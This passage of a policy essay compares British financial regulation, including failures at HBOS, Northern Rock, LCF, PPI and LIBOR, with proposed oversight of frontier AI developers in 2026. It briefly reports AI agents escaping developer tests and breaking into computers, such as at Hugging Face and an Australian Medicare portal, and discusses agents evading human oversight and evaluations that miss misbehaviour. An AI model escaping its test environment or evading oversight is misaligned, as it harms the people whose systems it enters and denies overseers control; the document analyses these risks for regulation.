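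Principle 11 has no such list and would surely cover an intrusion into a government health system. Schuett and colleagues wanted fairly specific reporting requirements, but the incidents suggest that legislators should adopt both a precise list with short deadlines and a general duty to report serious events they did not foresee.

### The four parts compared

| Arrangement | General duty of safety | Permission in advance | Supervision | Sanctions |
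|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | Yes | For the firm | Continuous for the largest firms | Fines, restrictions and bans |
| EU AI Act | Yes | No | Powers to demand information and test models | Large fines and withdrawal of models |
| SB 53 | No, but the firm must follow its own framework | No | Mostly by receiving reports | Small fines |
| RAISE Act | No, but the firm must follow its own framework | No | New office in the financial regulator | Small fines |
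| White House accord | Voluntary commitments | No | Auditors that companies hire | None in the accord |
| AISI | No | No | Tests by agreement | None |

None of the AI arrangements requires advance permission, but in June 2026 the American government in effect withheld it by holding back Anthropic and OpenAI models.

Frontier AI developers are also mostly unsupervised. The EU's AI Office can question them closely after an incident, but no government has yet tried the continuous supervision of frontier developers that Bennett proposes.

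### Britain's voluntary access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models by agreement with developers and is not a regulator. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament in May 2026 that AISI was one of the few laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they released their models, including with Anthropic over Mythos.

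Four months later Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI, as Semafor reported. This raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. By 12 October AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with leading developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). British officials' access to advanced models still depended on others agreeing to provide it.

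A bank must show the FCA its loan book if asked, but Anthropic broke no law by declining AISI's tests. Companies may have good reasons to limit who handles a powerful model. However, they are most likely to refuse tests that would be slow, embarrassing or expensive, and those may be the tests the public most needs.

### The MPs' ten gaps

Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, but found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The table compares each of the ten gaps the committee identified with the nearest arrangement in British finance.

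| Gap in the UK's AI framework | Nearest equivalent in finance |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harms and risks | Incomplete: the FCA has asked ministers how much risk to accept |
| Statutory access to models | Power to demand information |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Skilled-person reviews |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Principle 3, on management and control |
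| Safety evidence before release | Authorisation of the firm, though not of each product |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Principle 11 |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Restrictions on a firm's business |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | None |
| Liability and redress | The ombudsman and section 404 schemes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Rules on whistleblowing, which the Staley fine helped to enforce |

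Most of the gaps concern powers the FCA already has over banks, so Parliament would not have to invent them. Defining acceptable risk would be harder. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can download and modify the model. No regulator can then recall every copy. This has no real equivalent in finance, where the FCA could, for example, stop London Capital and Finance from selling more bonds. Nearly all useful scrutiny of these models therefore has to happen before release.

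The committee also points out that American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction develop most of the advanced models. The FCA deals with foreign firms partly by requiring them to get authorisation before they do regulated business in Britain. An AI law could set a similar condition for companies that sell access to a model in Britain, but it would do little about weights that a Chinese developer had already published online.

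### A duty to prevent harm

In *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says it thinks no single approach will be enough and proposes five that would work together: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The report's summary does not present any of them as borrowed from financial regulation. The report records that the witnesses at the committee's October hearing were AI researchers and representatives of developers and the government, and none came from a financial regulator.

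The duty to prevent harm is nevertheless close to the FCA's approach, particularly the Consumer Duty's requirement to avoid causing foreseeable harm. But a duty to prevent all harm would be impossible to meet, because somebody will misuse any popular model. A duty to take reasonable care, like the one in the FCA's Principle 3, would be more workable.

The committee wants the government to decide what risks society should accept, informed by researchers and answerable to Parliament. The FCA has had to make many of those decisions itself while asking ministers for guidance. The committee's arrangement would give an AI regulator a clearer target, but ministers who want investment from developers might set it too low. Parliament could reduce that danger by voting on the target in public.

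The committee also asks the government to explain how existing and new laws will fit together, which might prevent a dispute like the one over the PPI rules and the Principles.

Another parliamentary committee has gone further on who should regulate AI. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a single AI regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the law. A regulator for every use of AI would have a far larger job than one for frontier developers, and would overlap with the FCA, which already judges how banks use chatbots.

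### The government's position

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

The government's immediate plan is to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is already before Parliament and mainly concerns the security of essential services and the companies they depend on, including data centres. The Cabinet Office announced on 12 October that the government would explore strengthening the bill and the wider regime against AI-related risks, including agents that evade human oversight. It would also explore how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. The Business, Innovation,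 Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) said MPs would assess the proposed protections against the evidence they heard.

Reporting near misses is a good idea, because an agent that escapes and does no damage may reveal the same weakness as one that shuts down a hospital. But a law about essential services is poorly suited to requiring it. If an agent escaped from a developer's test and broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital might report an intrusion without knowing that an AI agent was responsible, while the developer would have the logs that explain what happened. If the agent broke into a small software company instead, there might be no essential service to make a report. The duty to report should therefore fall on the developer as well as the victim.

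Andy Burnham, the prime minister, went further in principle on 30 November. He told MPs that humans must remain in control of AI, and set out four principles, according to Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*:

- People must be able to control AI, notice when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts, perhaps working inside the laboratories, must be able to check how developers manage risks.
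- AI should serve good purposes, with developers keeping powerful models away from bad actors.

Burnham also quoted a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, although AISI was highly uncertain about this. He wants the principles to start an international discussion before Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

The four principles look a little like the FCA's, and independent experts inside laboratories would resemble the supervisors Bennett proposes. But Burnham's principles, unlike the FCA's, do not bind anyone. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked whether developers would accept them, and said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people at the leading laboratories, including Anthropic,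 had told him intervention was needed. They may mean it, but a company can support regulation in general and still resist inspection of its own files.

### Should AISI become the regulator?

At the Seoul summit in 2024, most frontier AI companies made voluntary safety commitments, including testing before release and telling governments how they manage risks. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Oli Ritchie, who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation, argues that a new regulator should enforce these commitments. He wants it to be separate from AISI, although AISI already has experts and working relationships with developers, and turning it into a regulator might seem quicker.

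AISI can warn a developer about a danger but cannot make the developer act. Ritchie thinks AISI is good at giving warnings but that Britain also needs ways to limit the harm. Ritchie also worries that developers may stop voluntarily giving AISI access to their models, because they may have less reason to share them as the models become more dangerous. For example, if AISI tells a developer about a new risk, the warning might later help somebody sue the developer for negligence.

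The main objection to creating a regulator is that companies might stop confiding in AISI if they feared it would pass on what they said. Ritchie therefore proposes strict limits on what AISI and the regulator share. AISI already keeps companies' secrets from existing regulators, such as the media regulator Ofcom. Ritchie adds that financial services solved a similar problem decades ago, but this overstates how well it was solved, since HMRC and the FCA both missed the problem with London Capital and Finance's ISAs.

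A strict barrier between AISI and the regulator could have worse results in AI. AISI might discover that a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons while the regulator, unaware of the finding, accepts the developer's safety case. An exception for serious dangers would help, but companies might then withhold the information it covers.

Parliament could instead require the developer, rather than AISI, to report to the regulator. AISI would tell the company what it had found, and the company would have to report anything serious within a few days, much as Principle 11 requires of a bank. Hiding a finding would be a separate offence. Companies might still refuse to let AISI test their models, so the regulator would also need the power to order a test.

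The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepted that Britain might eventually need a regulator for frontier AI, but noted a debate about timing because safety standards were still immature. That immaturity is a good reason to hold off on writing detailed standards, but a weaker reason to delay powers to inspect a model, demand a report or stop a release, since officials can use those powers before they know what a perfect safety test looks like.

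The regulator would also need to be independent of the industry. In the letter, Onwurah objected that the chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, planned to remain in the post while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. Onwurah asked whether the government considered any conflict of interest too serious to manage by having someone step aside from particular decisions. At a regulator overseeing about ten companies, an official who stepped aside from decisions about one of them would miss a large part of the job.

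## What the cases share, and which conditions carry over to AI

The FCA already has most of the powers that British AI law lacks. But the FCA and the FSA also had most of these powers during their worst failures, so the value of copying the powers depends on why those failures happened.

### Six causes of failure

| Cause | Clearest example | Also played a part in |
|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | Borderline PPI sales | Older car loans |
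| Narrow perimeter, or a narrow view of it | London Capital and Finance (LCF) | LIBOR |
| Supervisors saw a problem and did not act | HBOS | LCF, PPI |
| Too little skill or staff | Northern Rock | HBOS, LCF |
| Political pressure | HBOS | Northern Rock |
| Slow enforcement | HBOS's executives | PPI, car finance |

Only the vague standard is a fault of principles-based regulation itself. A regulator that used only rules could still understaff its bank supervision, ignore a caller who alleges fraud or take 14 years to finish dealing with a failed bank.

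But counting rows understates the problem. PPI cost the banks £38.3bn, far more than all the LIBOR fines, and nobody knows how much of that went to customers whose sales a careful bank could reasonably have considered fair. The causes also overlap. The official who approved LCF's application asked good questions but did not pursue the answers, perhaps for lack of nerve, training or time.

The cases in the table are also all well-known failures. The table leaves out banks that avoided a scandal by changing course after a difficult meeting with their supervisor, so it cannot show how often supervision works.

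### Would a detailed rule have done better?

A rule requiring deposits to fund at least half of a bank's lending would probably have exposed the problem at Northern Rock, where deposits funded only 31 per cent. Even a supervisor who never visited the bank would have seen the breach. But HBOS would have passed, because it had £100 of deposits for every £170 it lent, or 59 per cent.

HBOS needed a different rule, such as a limit on its assets relative to its capital. If it had been required to hold equity worth at least 5 per cent of its assets, its equity of about £22bn would have supported assets of £440bn, a third less than it had. That would have reduced its losses, though perhaps not enough to save it. The detailed capital rules that applied to HBOS did not restrain it.

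A rule keeping traders away from the staff who submitted LIBOR rates would have been easy to check and would have prevented much of the misconduct. No such rule existed, and the FSA could punish the misconduct afterwards only under its Principles.

PPI sellers already had detailed rules about written summaries, and many followed them while selling unsuitable policies. A ban on single-premium policies would have protected customers better than more rules about paperwork. In car finance, the ban on discretionary commission was a good rule, but it came seven years after the FCA began regulating the market. The ban on marketing speculative mini-bonds to ordinary investors would have stopped most of LCF's sales if the FCA had introduced it in 2015.

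In most of these cases, some rule would have worked better than the principle. But the rule is much easier to identify now than it was then, and the regulator usually had grounds to act without it. The rules that look best in hindsight are also quite blunt. They ban a product, cap a ratio or keep two groups of staff apart, and an official can check compliance without deciding whether a firm's judgement was sound.

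AI regulators could adopt some blunt rules early. For example, a requirement to test agents on computers with no outside connection might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. A regulator could impose this rule before deciding how much risk is acceptable, though it might have to allow exceptions because the rule would make some tests less realistic.

### Speed

Investigations that the FCA closed in 2023/24 took an average of 42 months, according to HSF Kramer (2025). If AI changes every three to six months, as the FCA's chief executive estimated, it would change 7 to 14 times during an investigation of that length.

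Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, reported that in AISI's tests the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The most recent models were well ahead of that trend.

| Episode in British finance | Months | Growth in task length over the same time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Longest of the FCA's ten recent fast enforcement cases | 16 | 9 times |
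| From the ombudsman's letter on PPI to the FSA's measures | 25 | 32 times |
| Average investigation closed in 2023/24 | 42 | 340 times |

A model that can complete tasks 340 times as long is not necessarily 340 times as dangerous, and the trend in task length may not last. But a regulator that took 42 months to punish a developer would probably be doing so over a model that hardly anybody still used.

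The FCA has become faster, at least at the start of a case. Of the 68 operations under investigation at the end of March 2026, 45 were less than two years old, according to the FCA's enforcement data. Another 59 had moved on to its decisions committee or the courts, and 39 of those were more than five years old, partly because criminal cases stay open until the courts have dealt with confiscation. The FCA also reduced its caseload by dropping old cases. Mondaq (2026) reports that the regulator had closed around 100 investigations without further action since 2023.

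Defenders of the FCA's model can fairly say that its emergency tool is the power to restrict a firm's business, not enforcement. The FCA can impose a restriction without the firm's agreement, and it can take effect immediately. An AI regulator with the same power could stop a release first and argue about fines later. On this view, the important delay is the time between the first warning and the restriction, which at LCF was more than two years.

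A restriction also needs a legal basis, and creating one can be slow. The National Audit Office's *Financial services regulation* (2023) gives the example of "buy now, pay later" loans, which the government announced in February 2021 that it would bring inside the FCA's perimeter. Almost three years later, it was still working on the legislation. An AI law with a narrow perimeter could be out of date for just as long, which is a reason to cover a developer's activities broadly from the start.

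### Capacity

In August 2023 the FCA had the equivalent of 4,584 full-time staff to regulate nearly 50,000 firms. The National Audit Office found that more than 17 per cent of staff had left in each of the previous two years, so the FCA had to recruit and train over 2,000 people to grow by about 600. Ten of its 11 most senior officials had held their posts for three years or less. Fewer staff were choosing to leave by the autumn, but a shortage of people who understood cryptocurrency had already delayed the registration of crypto firms.

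High turnover would particularly damage the close supervision that Bennett proposes. If 15 officials supervised one developer and 17 per cent of them left each year, only about six of the original team would remain after five years. The developer's staff would then know the history of most disagreements better than the regulator's officials did.

AISI also pays less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical talent into government. They call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against spreading them too thinly.

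A supervisor has to keep up with the developers, so AISI's resources should be compared with theirs. A government spokesperson called AISI the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, but that compares it with other governments' institutes. The latest Budget provided £500m for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AISI will receive only part of this. Even the full £500m is less than $1bn, the annual research spending at which Ball and Ramakrishnan would begin to regulate a company.

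But a regulator does not need to match a developer's budget, because examining a model costs far less than building one. At £300,000 each a year, including pay, computing and offices, 120 supervisors would cost £36m. Ten developers could cover this with an annual levy of £3.6m each, much as financial firms fund the FCA. That would allow salaries well above normal civil service rates, if ministers were willing to defend them.

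Software may help too. The FCA says automation has cut the time for handling simpler cases from up to four hours to about six minutes. Judging whether a safety case has missed a danger is more complex, but a supervisor could use similar tools to search a developer's logs and spend more time examining the results.

On balance, capacity looks like a problem that money and political support could solve. The FSA had neither in sufficient quantity before 2008.

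### What a supervisor can see

Financial firms report customer complaint figures to the FCA every six months, and the FCA uses them to guide its supervision, according to its *Firm complaints data 2025 H2*. Firms also file regular returns and answer one-off questions. The average firm received 15.8 data requests in 2025/26, according to the FCA's *A smarter regulator*.

The FCA could not always use the data it had. It collected 720,000 items in the year to July 2023, but the National Audit Office reports that in that month the FCA gave all four of its categories of data risk its most serious rating. In the LCF case, the FCA already had accounts and a return that should have alarmed it.

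Complaints have the great advantage of coming from outside the firm. But outsiders cannot complain about a model they do not know exists, so an AI supervisor would have to rely more on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves.

Researchers dispute how much those tests prove. Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field was "still far from a rigorous science of evaluations". The technology site Stuff describes a model that answered only four of ten questions correctly in one test, although it reliably did better elsewhere. One example shows that a low score can be misleading but not how often, and a supervisor needs to know how often before taking a low score as proof of safety.

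Even an honest test can miss misbehaviour. An agent that misbehaves 3 per cent of the time has about a one in 20 chance of behaving well in all 100 trials of a test. A company that then gave it 10,000 tasks a day could see 300 incidents a day. More trials would narrow the uncertainty, but only for situations that resemble the test.

Testing an AI model can also cause harm, such as a break-in to someone's computers, which is not a risk when a bank answers a questionnaire. According to Narayan, AISI reported one of the summer's incidents about its own work.

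But evaluations, unlike complaints, can find a problem before it affects the public. AISI's tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A supervisor can also run the same model through the same situation thousands of times, change one detail and run it again. Bank supervisors had no such way to test how HBOS would have fared under a different chief executive. With full access, AI supervisors might therefore learn more about a model than bank supervisors can about a bank, though they would still have to find out which models the company had.

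### Whether employees can speak

Employees are well placed to tell a supervisor what tests and documents leave out. The FCA received 1,369 disclosures from whistleblowers in 2025/26, a fifth more than the year before, and says more than 40 per cent of disclosures led to direct action. AI developers have far fewer employees than the financial industry, so a researcher who reports a concern may be easier to identify.

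On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but gave no details.

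The researchers gave a very different account. Balesni believed that the company had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that what the company had said about the firings had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

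The public evidence does not settle who is right. A developer has good reasons to control sensitive information, since details of a security weakness could help an attacker. But the dispute would be troubling for a supervisor whether three safety specialists did not follow OpenAI's policies on what they could share, as the company says, or somebody can lose their job for helping an invited evaluator, as the researchers say. Either way, a cautious colleague might decide to share less with evaluators in future.

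Some people are still willing to speak. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, four days after OpenAI's statement, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs they had left over safety concerns, and the MPs put their evidence to current representatives of four developers. But a supervisor needs to hear from people who still have access to the systems, and these witnesses had already left.

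The law could make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against reports to the regulator and give staff a secure channel, so that employees would not have to judge alone which details were safe to send. Experience in finance shows that a regulator can punish an executive who tries to unmask a whistleblower, but the LCF case also shows that collecting warnings is useless if nobody understands them.

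### When money cannot repair the harm

Compensation worked fairly well for PPI, but it could not undo a mass poisoning. The prospect of paying compensation is also a weak deterrent when the possible harm exceeds the company's value. Suppose a developer worth £100bn runs a 1 per cent risk of causing £500bn of damage. The expected harm is £5bn, but the owners can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is £1bn. They would refuse to spend £2bn on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though it would leave society £3bn better off on average.

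A bank's losses can also fall on others, as when taxpayers backed Northern Rock. Regulators deal with this partly by making banks hold capital, so that shareholders lose more of their own money before anyone else does. AI developers have no such requirement, and capital could not undo deaths caused by their systems.

Supporters of the FCA's approach can reasonably answer that it includes preventive tools, which an AI regulator could rely on more. Much of the harm from AI will also be repairable. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal had minor direct effects, and a regulator can learn from incidents like this before something worse happens. But relying more on prevention would change the FCA's approach considerably. The FCA usually approves a firm and then lets it launch products without asking permission, whereas a regulator worried about irreversible harm would have to examine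 particular AI models before their release.

### Developers in other countries

The FCA can take away a foreign bank's permission to do business in Britain. AISI has nothing similar to withhold.

In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers not to give AISI their new models until American agencies finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer take privileged access for granted. Two months later the prime minister was still relying on persuasion. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations.

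An authorisation requirement would give Britain more leverage over AI developers, and foreign headquarters need not prevent this. The FSA and FCA fined Citigroup, UBS and Deutsche Bank, all foreign banks. Google DeepMind has its main offices in London, although its parent company is American.

The threat to close the market might still fail. A developer could decide that British sales were not worth a delay everywhere else, and British businesses that depended on its model would then lobby for an exception. Closing the market would also not stop an agent in an American data centre from breaking into a British hospital's computer systems.

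Finance offers a partial precedent for that last problem. Losses on American mortgages helped bring down Northern Rock. A British regulator couldn't have prevented those losses, but it could have made the bank less vulnerable. Similarly, Britain can strengthen hospitals' computer systems without anyone's permission. AISI also does good testing, which developers and other governments want. Several national institutes already use Inspect, its evaluation software. That gives Britain influence over how others test models, though not the power to stop a release.

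### Agreement about what good practice is

To interpret Principle 3, banks can draw on decades of enforcement notices, ombudsman decisions and advice from career compliance specialists, yet they and the FSA still disagreed about PPI for years. AI developers have much less precedent and expertise to draw on.

Some of the scientific knowledge needed to regulate frontier AI is missing. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low. But a regulator could hardly fault a developer for not following good practice for superintelligence if nobody knows what good practice would be.

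Principles can be justified before people fully understand how to apply them. The FSA's principles were general before anyone had applied them to LIBOR, and each decision helped firms understand them. Some duties, such as not hiding a test result, also need no new science.

With only ten developers, a regulator could discuss a difficult question with all of them in the same week. The Prime Minister's Office says AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and these might give the discussions a starting point. But developers might then copy one another, as Black feared financial firms would, and if all ten used the same flawed test, they could all miss the same dangerous capability.

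This condition is therefore close to being met for the basic duties, but not for the most important question, which is how safe a very capable model has to be.

### A handful of companies

The small number of frontier developers is the strongest argument for supervising them closely, but regulators have missed or tolerated problems even when few firms mattered. Northern Rock and HBOS were among the few firms that the FSA was supposed to watch closely, and LIBOR's dollar panel had only 16 banks.

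Regulating only a few firms creates its own difficulties. Each firm is important to the economy, so stopping one is a political decision. The regulator has few cases to learn from, and a specialist who offends two or three developers has offended a large share of their potential employers. Cheap open-weight models may also spread advanced capabilities to companies that nobody supervises. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects the models' low cost and easy access to speed up adoption worldwide.

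The failures in supervising large banks had fairly ordinary causes, such as too few meetings and a review without financial analysis. A regulator with ten firms to supervise and enough staff should be able to avoid both. Having few firms makes good supervision feasible, but the regulator's managers still have to insist on it.

### Medicines and carbon emissions

Looking at other industries helps show whether these problems are peculiar to the FCA. *New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compares the regulation of finance, medicines and carbon emissions. It uses case studies based on interviews, workshops and existing research. Because finance is one of the three sectors, the findings are only partly independent of the FCA's record.

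They agree that an AI regulator would need legal powers, adequate resources and independence over the long term, and that voluntary schemes cannot replace a public regulator that can enforce its decisions. On political pressure, they conclude that giving regulators secondary duties to promote innovation or competitiveness can compromise safety without much public benefit. The FCA's recent record alone would not justify that conclusion, because its enforcement figures do not yet show such an effect, but the HBOS case shows how it might happen.

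Medicines are the more useful comparison for irreversible harm, because regulators assess a drug before patients can buy it. Davies and Smakman suggest a similar assessment of AI products. They also want monitoring after release, since a system's behaviour can change with new data. However, they found that some sectors had not done this particularly well. An AI regulator should therefore not approve a doubtful model on the promise of careful monitoring later.

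They favour an ombudsman for people harmed by AI, and say that ombudsmen have been effective elsewhere. The backlog of PPI complaints suggests that such a body would need to be able to grow quickly.

### The seven assumptions

The British record and the events of 2026 bear on each of the assumptions behind the proposal by Schuett and colleagues.

| Assumption | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
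| A. Risks are poorly understood and changing | Supported | Agents acted in ways their operators had not expected |
| B. Safety practices are new | Supported | Disputed evaluations and no agreed measure of safety |
| C. Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Weakened | HBOS, Barclays and AISI's testing software |
| D. Developers' incentives differ from the public's | Supported | PPI and LIBOR, by analogy |
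| E. Regulators lack expertise and information | Supported | The FCA's skills shortages and AISI's lack of legal access |
| F. Regulators can judge practices better than they can write rules | Weakened | HBOS and LCF |
| G. Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Untested | No completed case under the EU's general duties |

The supported assumptions explain why detailed rules would be hard to write and why somebody should watch developers closely. Assumptions C and F matter more to whether watching developers under general duties would work.

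The banks are evidence against C, because they knew their own businesses best and still did not design good controls. For years, Barclays had no controls on its LIBOR submissions. AI developers probably deserve more credit than the banks, because outsiders cannot easily invent safeguards for models they cannot use. But a government body wrote Inspect, so developers are not the only source of good methods. Davies and Smakman argue that regulators and independent bodies should lead the development of tests because companies might otherwise game them. A regulator could accept this argument and still let developers design their own safeguards.

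F combines two abilities that are separate in the British cases. HBOS's supervisors correctly judged many of the bank's weaknesses but failed to make it change, while at LCF officials did not recognise the problem. The FCA did, however, write workable bans on discretionary commission and mini-bonds once it understood them. In those cases, writing the rule was easier than making thousands of good individual judgements.

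F could still hold for AI, where there are only a few firms to judge and rules would soon go out of date. But HBOS's supervisors removed items from their list of concerns to save staff time, and Tarullo found that US bank supervisors let known weaknesses last for years. A government that relies on F should therefore require supervisors to record each serious concern, set a date for fixing it, and explain to a senior official if they drop it.

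Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if adequate safety measures existed, people outside the companies could innovate about as well as those inside, and legal certainty was a major goal. In 2024 they thought these conditions did not hold overall, though some specific rules were already possible. Inspect is modest evidence that outsiders can innovate comparably well, but adequate safety measures for the most dangerous capabilities are still a long way off.

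G is hard to judge because developers have faced enforceable general duties only since August 2026, in the European Union. Large banks survived the uncertainty over PPI, at great expense, and frontier developers can afford lawyers, but a company's wealth does not determine how it responds to uncertainty. A developer that cannot tell whether a model is safe enough to release may keep it for internal use, where the model can still do a great deal of work and officials can inspect much less under most existing laws.
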